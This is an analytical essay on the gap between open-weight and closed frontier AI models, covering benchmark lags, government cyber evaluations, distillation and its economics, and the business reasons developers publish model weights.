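The new measure explains only part of the fall in the lag from a year to a few months. On the ECI, too, open models took about 14 months to match GPT-4, which DeepSeek-V2 did in May 2024. The lag then shrank quickly. In July, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, within the margin of error. Open models stayed level with the best closed models until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

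That was the closest an open model has come to leading on this measure, and Meta, its developer, had plenty of money. Epoch AI estimates that Meta used about 40 per cent more training compute than Anthropic did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The episode shows that an open model can reach the frontier when its developer pays for a frontier-scale training run, but it is not evidence that a laboratory with little compute can build one.

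### Tests that show a longer lag

Open models lag further behind closed models on private benchmarks, whose organisers keep the questions secret, than on public ones. In May 2026 the best open models scored about as well on eight private benchmarks as the best closed models had 8 to 10 months earlier. On nine public benchmarks the lag was 4 to 6 months, so the public benchmarks understated the lag by almost a factor of two.

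These figures come from about 110 cases in which an open model reached a score that a closed model had already reached. DeepSeek's R1, for example, matched several of o1-preview's scores in January 2025, and each match counts as a lag of 4.3 months. Some of the private tests are not completely secret. OpenAI has had access to material from one of them, the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. This access may have raised the closed models' scores and made the gap look larger than it is.

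Tests of particular skills also tend to show a gap of more than four months. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of cyber capabilities, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier. Open models trailed by about 7 months on Epoch's furniture-assembly test, which uses 60 photographs of three IKEA builds to assess visual and spatial reasoning.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months. The 4-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a software flaw or breaking weak encryption. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6.

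The longer figure comes from simulated networks where the model must carry out a whole attack by itself. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled, finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacks hacking skill or the ability to keep working on a long task.

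The American counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds the model roughly equal to GPT-5.2 overall, which implies a lag of six months. According to Digital Today, an earlier CAISI evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro near the level of GPT-5, about eight months behind.

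The same two models look much closer to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) used that index to find the earliest closed model that had matched each record-setting open one.

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
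| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, overall | about 8 months | about 6 months |

DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag is nearly four times as long on CAISI's measure as on the Artificial Analysis index. Even on the index, open models look further behind when compared by score rather than by time. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

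### Disagreement about the trend

Several of these sources suggest that open models are catching up. AISI measured a lag in cyber capabilities of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and of 4 to 7 months in 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found a lag of almost 10 months when DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, and of 2 to 3.5 months more recently.

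In the comparison of 17 public and private benchmarks, by contrast, the lag on both kinds of test was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. R1 is a reasoning model and V3 is not, so the gap may really have narrowed sharply in the month between their releases. That doesn't explain why the two series differ after that.

Open models also did worse in 2025 on WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that no open model had matched o1 on the test after 11 months. On the ECI, by contrast, the May 2025 version of R1 was within a point of o1.

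Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that the gap widens and narrows in cycles. A leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, then the others work out what it did and catch up. Cloutier and colleagues divide the history into three eras and use different benchmarks for each, because old tests become too easy. They find that in each era, open models matched the first closed model in about half the time it took in the previous era. This took 8.5 months in the era of reasoning models and 4.8 months in the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools.

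Three eras are very little evidence for a trend, and the last figure depends on where the era begins. Cloutier and colleagues start it with Claude Opus 4.5, which Kimi K2.6 overtook after 4.8 months. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their own tests, and open models needed six months to pass it. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the time fell by less than a third. Catching up with the first model of an era is also easier than catching up with the frontier, which has advanced by then.

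Taken together, the measurements support a lag of several months since 2024 but no firm conclusion about its direction.

### Sources of error

Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the gap, since open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more closely to public ones.

GLM-5.2 looks like an example. Z.ai described its coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it far weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The table compares GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released two months earlier.

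| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (software, not public) | 41.7% | 78.0% | 5.0 |
| ExploitBench (cyber, public) | 21.4% | 40.7% | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, public) | 91.4% | 95.5% | 2.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software, public) | 75.3% | 81.0% | 1.4 |

Percentage points are misleading near the top of a scale, so the last column compares the odds of success. The odds are the score divided by its distance from 100. Moving from 91.4 to 95.5 per cent doubles the odds, although sampling error could account for much of that difference. CAISI's overall index also uses odds, adding 400 points for each tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task.

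The two software tests differ most, and the gap is smaller on the public one, as expected if open models are tuned to public tests. But the gap on ExploitBench is large even though that test is public, so whether a test is public is not the only factor. Open models may also fall further behind on harder work.

Faulty hosting can make open models look worse than they are. Organisers of private tests often run an open model through an outside hosting company that promises not to keep the questions, and a small mistake in the company's set-up can lower the score unnoticed. CAISI avoided this by downloading GLM-5.2 and running it on servers it controlled. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores, so the low PortBench result is unlikely to be a hosting error.

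Smaller testing choices also affect scores. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5 to 10 per cent lower without an answer format that Z.ai had supplied. AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimate open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

Many estimates of the lag rest on few results. Epoch AI's average for early 2026 depends on a handful of record-setting open models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not yet have enough benchmark results for an ECI score. CAISI estimated the cyber ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks. Luck also affects the estimates, since the first model to pass a given score often had an unusually good run. Organisers usually test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at an early lucky result and makes the lag look longer.

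The measured lag can change by months depending on whether a model is dated from its announcement or its release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. DeepSeek-V3.2 was seven and a half months behind o3's release and more than 11 months behind its announcement. An open model's launch and the release of its weights can also fall on different dates. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but held back the weights while it finished its safety work, as Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. GLM-5.3 was therefore a closed model until Z.ai published the weights.

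Measuring the lag from release dates also understates how far open models are behind the strongest models in existence, because leading developers have models they haven't released yet. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in use

Benchmarks are an imperfect guide to whether a model is useful for paid work. Cloutier and colleagues say that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite the attention it received. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that produced most of Anthropic's recent growth. Demand for open models appears strong. Fireworks, a company that hosts them, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March 2026.

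Kimi K3 scores higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's combined benchmark, but the firm's staff still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. They say that Anthropic has built better products around its model, such as the coding tool Claude Code, and that public benchmarks are easy to train for. One firm's preference is weak evidence, but it is consistent with private test results. Kimi K3's cyber results are also consistent with those tests. The Decoder describes the cyber results as well behind those of the leading American models and in line with AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag.

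GLM-5.3 raised similar doubts because it performs so well for its size. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* discusses whether the results are real, since the model seems to match the best publicly available American models. The article's simplest explanation is that Z.ai is very good at its work and has been developing this line of models since 2021.

Price can matter more to users than a lag of a few months. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. It calculates that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, so the actual computing costs may differ.

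### A steady lag behind a faster frontier

A constant lag in months means a larger gap in capability when the frontier advances faster. According to Epoch AI, models that don't reason have gained 6 ECI points a year, compared with 14 for the frontier. A six-month lag is a gap of 3 points at the slower rate and 7 at the faster one. If the frontier's pace doubled to 28 points a year, the gap would be 14 points.

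To keep a steady lag behind an accelerating frontier, open models must speed up too, and so far they have. Epoch AI's highest score for an open model rose from 133.1 with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 151.6 with Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, also 14 points a year.

But even if the lag stays the same, the followers' disadvantage grows when the leaders' effective compute grows faster. By the earlier formula, a six-month lag means a fourfold disadvantage in effective compute when the leaders' grows 15-fold a year, and a sevenfold disadvantage when it grows 50-fold.

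In fast-moving fields, a few months can separate a useful model from a poor one. The best score on Epoch AI's furniture test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. At that average pace, open models' seven-month lag amounts to about 36 percentage points.

AISI treats the lag in cyber capabilities as time for defenders to prepare. If the frontier speeds up and the lag stays the same, defenders have the same number of months to prepare for a larger jump. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded. AISI cautions that the lag it measured does not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

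## How much outsiders gain by training on stronger models' outputs

The best open models trail the closed frontier by less time than a tenfold difference in computing power would suggest. One possible reason is distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, which lets a developer benefit from an expensive training run without paying for it. People disagree about how much this helps, and the question became more pressing in 2026, when leading companies began restricting access to some of their strongest models.

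### How distillation works

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. The developer collects a large set of questions and puts each one to the teacher, often several times. The developer saves the answers, along with the teacher's written reasoning if that is visible, then discards the bad answers, for instance by checking calculations or running programs against tests. The developer then fine-tunes the student on the remaining text, adjusting its parameters until it predicts the teacher's words accurately.

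*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek built a training set of about 800,000 examples in this way. For about 600,000 reasoning examples, DeepSeek sampled several answers per question from an intermediate version of R1. It kept only correct answers and removed text that mixed languages or was hard to read. The other 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing and translation. The full set had about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

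Creating the examples took about 5,000 chip-hours, or $10,000. Training a 32-billion-parameter student model on them for three passes would cost around $5,000 more, at $2 per chip-hour and 30 per cent utilisation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which comes to about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP for the three passes.

The original method gave the student more information than the teacher's final answer. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained the student to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible answer. An image classifier may think a photograph of a BMW very unlikely to show a garbage truck, but far less likely still to show a carrot. Those small probabilities teach the student which things resemble each other. The teacher's scores z become probabilities q by the formula:

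q_i = exp(z_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)

Raising the temperature, T, spreads the probabilities more evenly, so unlikely answers influence the student more. In a test on handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also learned to match a larger network, which made 67.

Outsiders can't use this method on closed models because the companies that sell access don't reveal the probabilities it requires, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Outsiders have to learn from the generated text alone, while a leading company can also use the probabilities when it distils its own models.

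Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. In DeepSeek's GRPO method, the model makes several attempts at a question and a checker gives each one a reward r. Training makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 fail, their rewards are identical, so the model learns nothing from the question.

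Distillation prepares a model well for reinforcement learning because it can make correct attempts more likely. A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has only a 15 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If training on a teacher's answers raises its success rate to 20 per cent, that chance becomes 97 per cent.

A newer method, on-policy distillation, combines the two. The student makes its own attempts and the teacher assesses them token by token, which gives much more detailed feedback than one reward per attempt. According to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), this usually means moving the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. An outsider can therefore use an open-weight teacher, but generally not a closed one.

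### What small models learned from R1

DeepSeek fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the 800,000 examples and did no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH-500), a science test (GPQA Diamond) and a programming test (LiveCodeBench). For comparison, it also includes OpenAI's GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering.

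| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

R1 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, so even the largest student stores far less than its teacher. Scores fall as the students get smaller, but much faster in some subjects than in others. The smallest model scored higher than GPT-4o in mathematics but far lower in science and programming, so a small student can evidently learn one skill well without acquiring all of its teacher's abilities.

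Guo and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning without a teacher on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After more than 10,000 training steps, or over five million attempts at their settings, it solved 47.0 per cent of the AIME problems. The distilled version solved 72.6 per cent and also scored higher on the other three tests. For a model of this size, then, distillation was cheaper and more effective than reinforcement learning alone. Guo and colleagues still think that advancing the frontier may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

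An outsider would probably gain less from training on a closed model's outputs, because closed models usually hide their reasoning, whereas DeepSeek had all of R1's. According to Interconnects, Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning to users, probably for fear of distillation. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that a model's outputs are very hard to train on without its reasoning.

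### From test scores to compute savings

In his Epoch AI essay on compute-poor laboratories, Anson Ho estimates that the R1 examples saved pre-training compute by a factor of several on GPQA and hundreds or more on MATH. Because these estimates differ so much, he is wary of relying on individual benchmarks, so he looked for student models that kept most of their ability across many subjects.

One of Ho's examples is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit that publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports training a 32-billion-parameter model on about a sixth as many tokens as Alibaba used for Qwen 3 32B. Ho writes that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size, but the paper claims only that it narrowed the gap with them. The improved Olmo 3.1 beat Qwen 3 on 7 of 16 benchmarks and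 trailed it by about ten points on GPQA.

The two models are the same size, so training on a sixth of the tokens took roughly a sixth of the compute. But Olmo 3 also benefited from careful data selection and reinforcement learning, so Ho treats the sixfold reduction as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

That figure also leaves out the cost of running the teacher models. Training Olmo 3 took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million. Lambert, who worked on the project, says in Interconnects that the team used millions more chip-hours, on a supercomputer and in the cloud, to generate synthetic data. Not all of those chips were H100s, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but producing the data may have taken as much computing as training on it. A laboratory that buys answers from a closed model doesn't need chips to generate them, which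 is especially useful if it has money but is short of hardware.

Ho's other example is OpenAI's "mini" models, which the company distilled from larger ones. Judging by their speed, the mini models may have several times fewer parameters. In one set of comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the mini models are often worse at recalling facts.

Based on this evidence, he tentatively estimates that distillation saves several-fold but probably not tenfold. He would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept its broad abilities. The estimate is rough because using fewer tokens and using fewer parameters are different kinds of saving. In the R1 and OpenAI examples, the developer also controlled the teacher, whereas an outsider copying a closed model does not.

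### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using its Claude models to train their own, in violation of its terms of service. It alleged that the laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
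|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, tool and computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from technical records, and that other companies confirmed some of its findings. It has published a summary of this evidence but not the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. Anthropic also competes with the accused companies and uses the case to argue for American export controls on chips. None of the three appears to have responded publicly.

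OpenAI had earlier accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning to train R1. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek's V3, the basis for R1, was trained on web pages containing many answers generated by OpenAI models. They say DeepSeek did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pre-training, but this does not show what it used in later stages.

Lambert estimates in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming Anthropic's counts are right and each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had about 20 billion. The largest 2025 set among the well-known public ones listed in RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* has about 10 billion, up from 10 million in a 2023 set.

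Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible and suspects they were a small team's experiment. Yet by his own assumption about their length, they would total between 1.5 and 4 billion tokens, which is close to the size of the R1 set. Some of the exchanges were requests for Claude to grade answers, though, so they may have been much shorter. The number of tokens is also a crude guide to how much a student model gains, because researchers often find that training on a particular teacher's outputs makes the student worse.

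### Copied examples and trial and error

Anthropic claims that these Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. A week before the accusations, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that constant distillation probably explained a large portion of open models' ability to keep up, but that reinforcement learning was making it less relevant. In his response to Anthropic, he no longer called distillation a crucial factor in the laboratories' fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

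His main reason is that a developer can't outsource reinforcement learning to a stronger model. The model being trained has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing. The developer also needs suitable tasks and reliable ways to check the answers. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning. Lambert replies that there were very few samples, and that using the strongest models as graders throughout training would cost too much for a modest benefit.

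A simple calculation shows why the change matters. Suppose distillation makes a share s of the compute needed to match a model ten times cheaper and does nothing for the rest. The overall saving is then:

saving = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ 10)

If s is 80 per cent, the student needs 3.6 times less compute, compared with 1.6 times less if s is 40 per cent. With a tenfold compute gap and the leaders' effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the earlier formula gives a lag of about four and a half months in the first case and eight in the second. These shares are illustrative, since nobody outside the laboratories knows the real ones.

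*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that losing access to American models would not hamper Chinese laboratories much, because distillation mainly saves them money rather than giving them an ability they lack. American companies pay human experts, through firms such as Scale and Mercor, to write out solutions to difficult problems. Chinese laboratories could hire experts at home, the paper argues, but they distil, as Zyphra does, because it is cheaper and easier.

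The article also cites R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on examples. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, but this may partly reflect earlier exposure to OpenAI's answers, since the same base model had been trained on web pages containing them. Guo and colleagues ran a better test on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before the first reasoning model existed. It scored 22.3 per cent on AIME after reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9 per cent for the conventionally fine-tuned version. Reinforcement learning can therefore teach reasoning without a reasoning model to copy, though this small model still scored far below the distilled ones.

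By contrast, the Institute for Progress estimates that distillation cuts America's lead by about half. There is also evidence that the practice is common. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to fine-tuning on Claude's text. Ho mentions an analysis of the words models tend to use, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but he isn't sure how far to trust it. Such traces show where some training data came from, but they are weak evidence of how much it helped.

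Distillation may matter most when a follower enters a new field. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American laboratories are far ahead. A follower could use a leading model's answers for its first round of fine-tuning, then continue with its own data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, losing access to the strongest models would hurt followers first in new skills and have little effect on established ones, such as competition mathematics.

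### When the best models are not for sale

Developers who copy a model depend on someone else to build and release it. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release during MiniMax's distillation campaign. However, a model trained on another's outputs can sometimes outperform it. Lambert notes in Interconnects that one version of Claude Sonnet outperformed the larger Claude Opus of the time, and he credits much of this to distillation inside Anthropic.

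Leading companies restricted several important releases in 2026. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview in the spring. OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra widely but reserved its full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, as Axios reported in September. Google restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, according to Business Today.

Such restrictions can lengthen the real lag without changing the lag measured by release dates. Suppose a company withholds a finished model for six months, and an open model matches it four months after its release. The lag is four months by release dates but ten months from the day the company finished the model. At its recent pace, the frontier advances about 7 ECI points in six months. The delay would be shorter if followers used those six months to improve by other means.

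A model that never reaches the public or an outside tester would not appear in the measurements. Open models might then seem to be catching up because the visible frontier had slowed. Independent testing reduces this problem. For example, AISI measured the cyber capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview despite its limited release.

Outsiders can train on Astra's general answers, but the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Open models might therefore fall further behind in hacking while their lag on a general index stayed the same. Reinforcement learning could close some of that gap, since a program can often check whether an attack on a test system has worked.

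According to Interconnects, leading laboratories use internal models to generate training data. A company that withholds a model can still distil it into the products it sells, while outsiders can't train on the model's outputs. Distillation then helps the leader, which reverses the advantage Ho attributes to compute-poor laboratories.

There are reasons to doubt that the effect will be large. Lambert says the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that teams building open training sets have struggled to learn from the newest ones. He also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have helped train Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, both of which did well without it. In Interconnects, he writes that he expects changes to distillation, including new regulation, will not decide the balance between open and closed models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary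 setback that would hurt independent laboratories most. Larger companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data from their own products.

Outsiders can also learn from open models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. This gave the company a legal alternative to GPT and Claude, whose terms prohibit such use. But if outsiders could train only on one another's outputs, they could not use this method to gain skills that none of them had yet developed.

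Leading laboratories have a commercial reason not to restrict all access to their models. Lambert argues in Interconnects that a company determined to prevent distillation could offer its models only inside its own products, but that no leading laboratory would risk withdrawing the service that other developers build on. Judging by the releases of 2026, companies seem to be compromising by selling most capabilities and holding back the most dangerous ones, at least for a time.

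A longer lag in 2027 would not prove that restricted releases had caused it, because the American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies came soon after the restrictions on Astra and Argon. If Chinese open models fall further behind, researchers will have to separate the effect of losing access to stronger models' outputs from the effect of losing computing power. Laboratories in Europe and the United States, which the chip rule does not affect, would make a useful comparison.

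## Who pays for open models near the frontier

Training on a stronger model's outputs makes catching up cheaper, but someone still has to pay for the experiments, the reinforcement learning and the final run. Companies with wealthy investors or another profitable business have nearly always paid for the strongest open models. In autumn 2026, the main ones included Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek in China, Meta in the United States and Mistral in France. Non-profits work on a smaller scale. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, for instance, has about 1 per cent as many parameters as Moonshot's Kimi K3. Open models will stay near the frontier only if these companies can keep raising money and choose to keep spending it on models they give away.

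### The cost of giving a model away

A developer pays to develop a model once, however many people use it, while every token adds a small running cost. The developer of a closed model charges more than the running cost and uses the difference to fund development. Once a developer publishes the weights, any company with suitable chips can sell the same model without having paid to develop it. When Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open in October 2026, at least seven outside platforms offered access to it, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026).

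A developer that relies on selling tokens breaks even when:

tokens served = development cost ÷ margin per token

Suppose a model costs $500 million to develop and the developer earns $0.20 per million tokens after running costs. The developer must then serve 2.5 quadrillion tokens to recover that cost. At the rate that Cloutier and colleagues report, the hosting company Fireworks would need about two months to process that many tokens across all its models. A development cost of $500 million is plausible for a leading open model. If the main stage of Kimi K3's training cost about $45 million and made up the same share of research compute as final runs did at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, the total would be roughly $200 million to $450 million before salaries.

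Competition from hosts reduces the margin. Suppose the model costs $0.30 per million tokens to run and the developer charges $0.50. A host can charge $0.35 and still make a profit. If the developer matches that price, its margin falls to $0.05 and it has to serve 10 quadrillion tokens. It has to serve them quickly, because a better model will probably appear within months. The last column of the table is based on 180 days of sales.

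| Margin per million tokens | Tokens needed to recover $500 million | Tokens per day for 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 0.5 quadrillion | 2.8 trillion |
| $0.20 | 2.5 quadrillion | 14 trillion |
| $0.05 | 10 quadrillion | 56 trillion |
| $0.02 | 25 quadrillion | 139 trillion |

These totals include only tokens that the developer serves itself. Prices are also falling. DeepSeek made permanent a 75 per cent discount on V4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026), and Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro a third below K3.

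A developer that publishes its weights may lose useful data as well as sales. Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects that laboratories increasingly improve their models by learning from how people use them at work, for example through coding tools. A developer can't learn much from customers who run its model on someone else's servers.

Some developers now use licences to recover part of the lost income. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign an agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. Mistral requires a commercial licence from anyone who offers Mistral Large 4 as a service, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Mistral released the previous version, Large 3, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Neither company charges businesses that run its model only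 for their own use.

Developers can also sell access to a model through their own services before releasing the weights. Moonshot did this for 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Mistral did it for 23 days with Large 4. These periods are too short for a developer to recover much of the development cost.

Even so, an open developer can earn substantial revenue. Moonshot passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in August, according to Bloomberg figures in Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). It sells its own apps and a faster version of the model, which many customers may find easier than hosting it themselves. If half of that revenue were left after running costs, it would pay for one $500 million model a year. Moonshot's margin is not public, and its next models will probably cost more.

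### Why companies publish anyway

Some companies profit from products that people use with AI models, which economists call complementary goods. Nvidia is an example, because everyone who runs an open model needs chips. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models and is working with other developers to expand access to open models. A company that makes $50 billion a year in profit from a complementary product would recover the cost of a $500 million model if the model raised that profit by 1 per cent for one year.

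Mistral hopes to sell computing services alongside its models. It is borrowing $830 million for a data centre near Paris. According to heise's *Mistral AI*, the company aims its Medium 3.5 model mainly at customers who want European control over their data, low prices and the option of hosting the model themselves. Publishing the weights lets cautious customers try a model on their own machines, and some may later pay Mistral to run it.

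Meta has wanted to avoid depending on rivals and to weaken their hold on the market. In a July 2024 letter defending open models, Mark Zuckerberg compared closed models to Apple's control of the iPhone, where Meta has to accept Apple's rules and fees. Meta also lacked a large cloud business to sell AI through. NZ Herald's *Meta releases open source AI model* explains that Meta hoped free models would give it the kind of influence Google gets from Android. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reports that two years after the letter, while announcing low prices for the closed model Muse Spark 1.1, Zuckerberg said other laboratories' pricing "is very extreme and has very high margins". Meta can therefore undercut its rivals without publishing weights, and its advertising revenue can pay for either approach.

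Publishing also helps little-known companies win users. Chinese developers gained trust, worldwide adoption and brand recognition this way "at the cost of revenue", according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Mistral gave a similar reason for opening its Mistral 3 models, saying that this "empowers the developer community". A widely used model may also help a company hire researchers, and it does help it raise money. After Kimi K3 appeared in July, Moonshot raised $3.5 billion, up from the $1 billion to $2 billion it had originally sought.

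China's national policy supports open models, at least for now. The government says it wants AI to be cheap and accessible, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek champions China’s bid to flood the world with cheap AI* (2026), and a state-backed fund has invested in DeepSeek. But in October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the core technology of some of the largest models, with thresholds including two trillion parameters and 10^26 FLOP of training compute. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the aim was to ensure "the safety and controllability" of the technology.

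The draft offers streamlined procedures such as automatic licensing for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so it does not appear to be an attempt to end open releases. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes a post in which a state-affiliated account said that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had already registered to release models openly abroad. On 4 November, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is above the two-trillion-parameter threshold. The controls would still give Beijing a way to restrict later releases. Because they exempt access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, stricter licensing would encourage Chinese companies to sell access abroad and keep their weights at home.

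Some founders also seem to believe in openness for its own sake. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he puts basic research and artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of short-term profit and plans to keep building open-source models. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that he repeated his commitment to AGI several times during the fundraising. The terms of the deal protect his freedom to act on these beliefs. Private investors had to commit their money for at least five years, without voting rights, to a partnership that Liang manages. Only the state-backed fund received a vote. But openness is also part of DeepSeek's appeal to users, so his statement doesn't show what he would do if publishing began to hurt the company.

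### Companies that changed their minds

Meta has changed course twice. Zuckerberg argued in his 2024 letter that open source would ensure "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Meta's Llama 4 models then disappointed users, and Fortune (2026) reports that the company admitted using specialised, unreleased versions to raise its benchmark scores. Meta reorganised its AI work and in April 2026 launched Muse Spark as a closed model, mainly for its own products.

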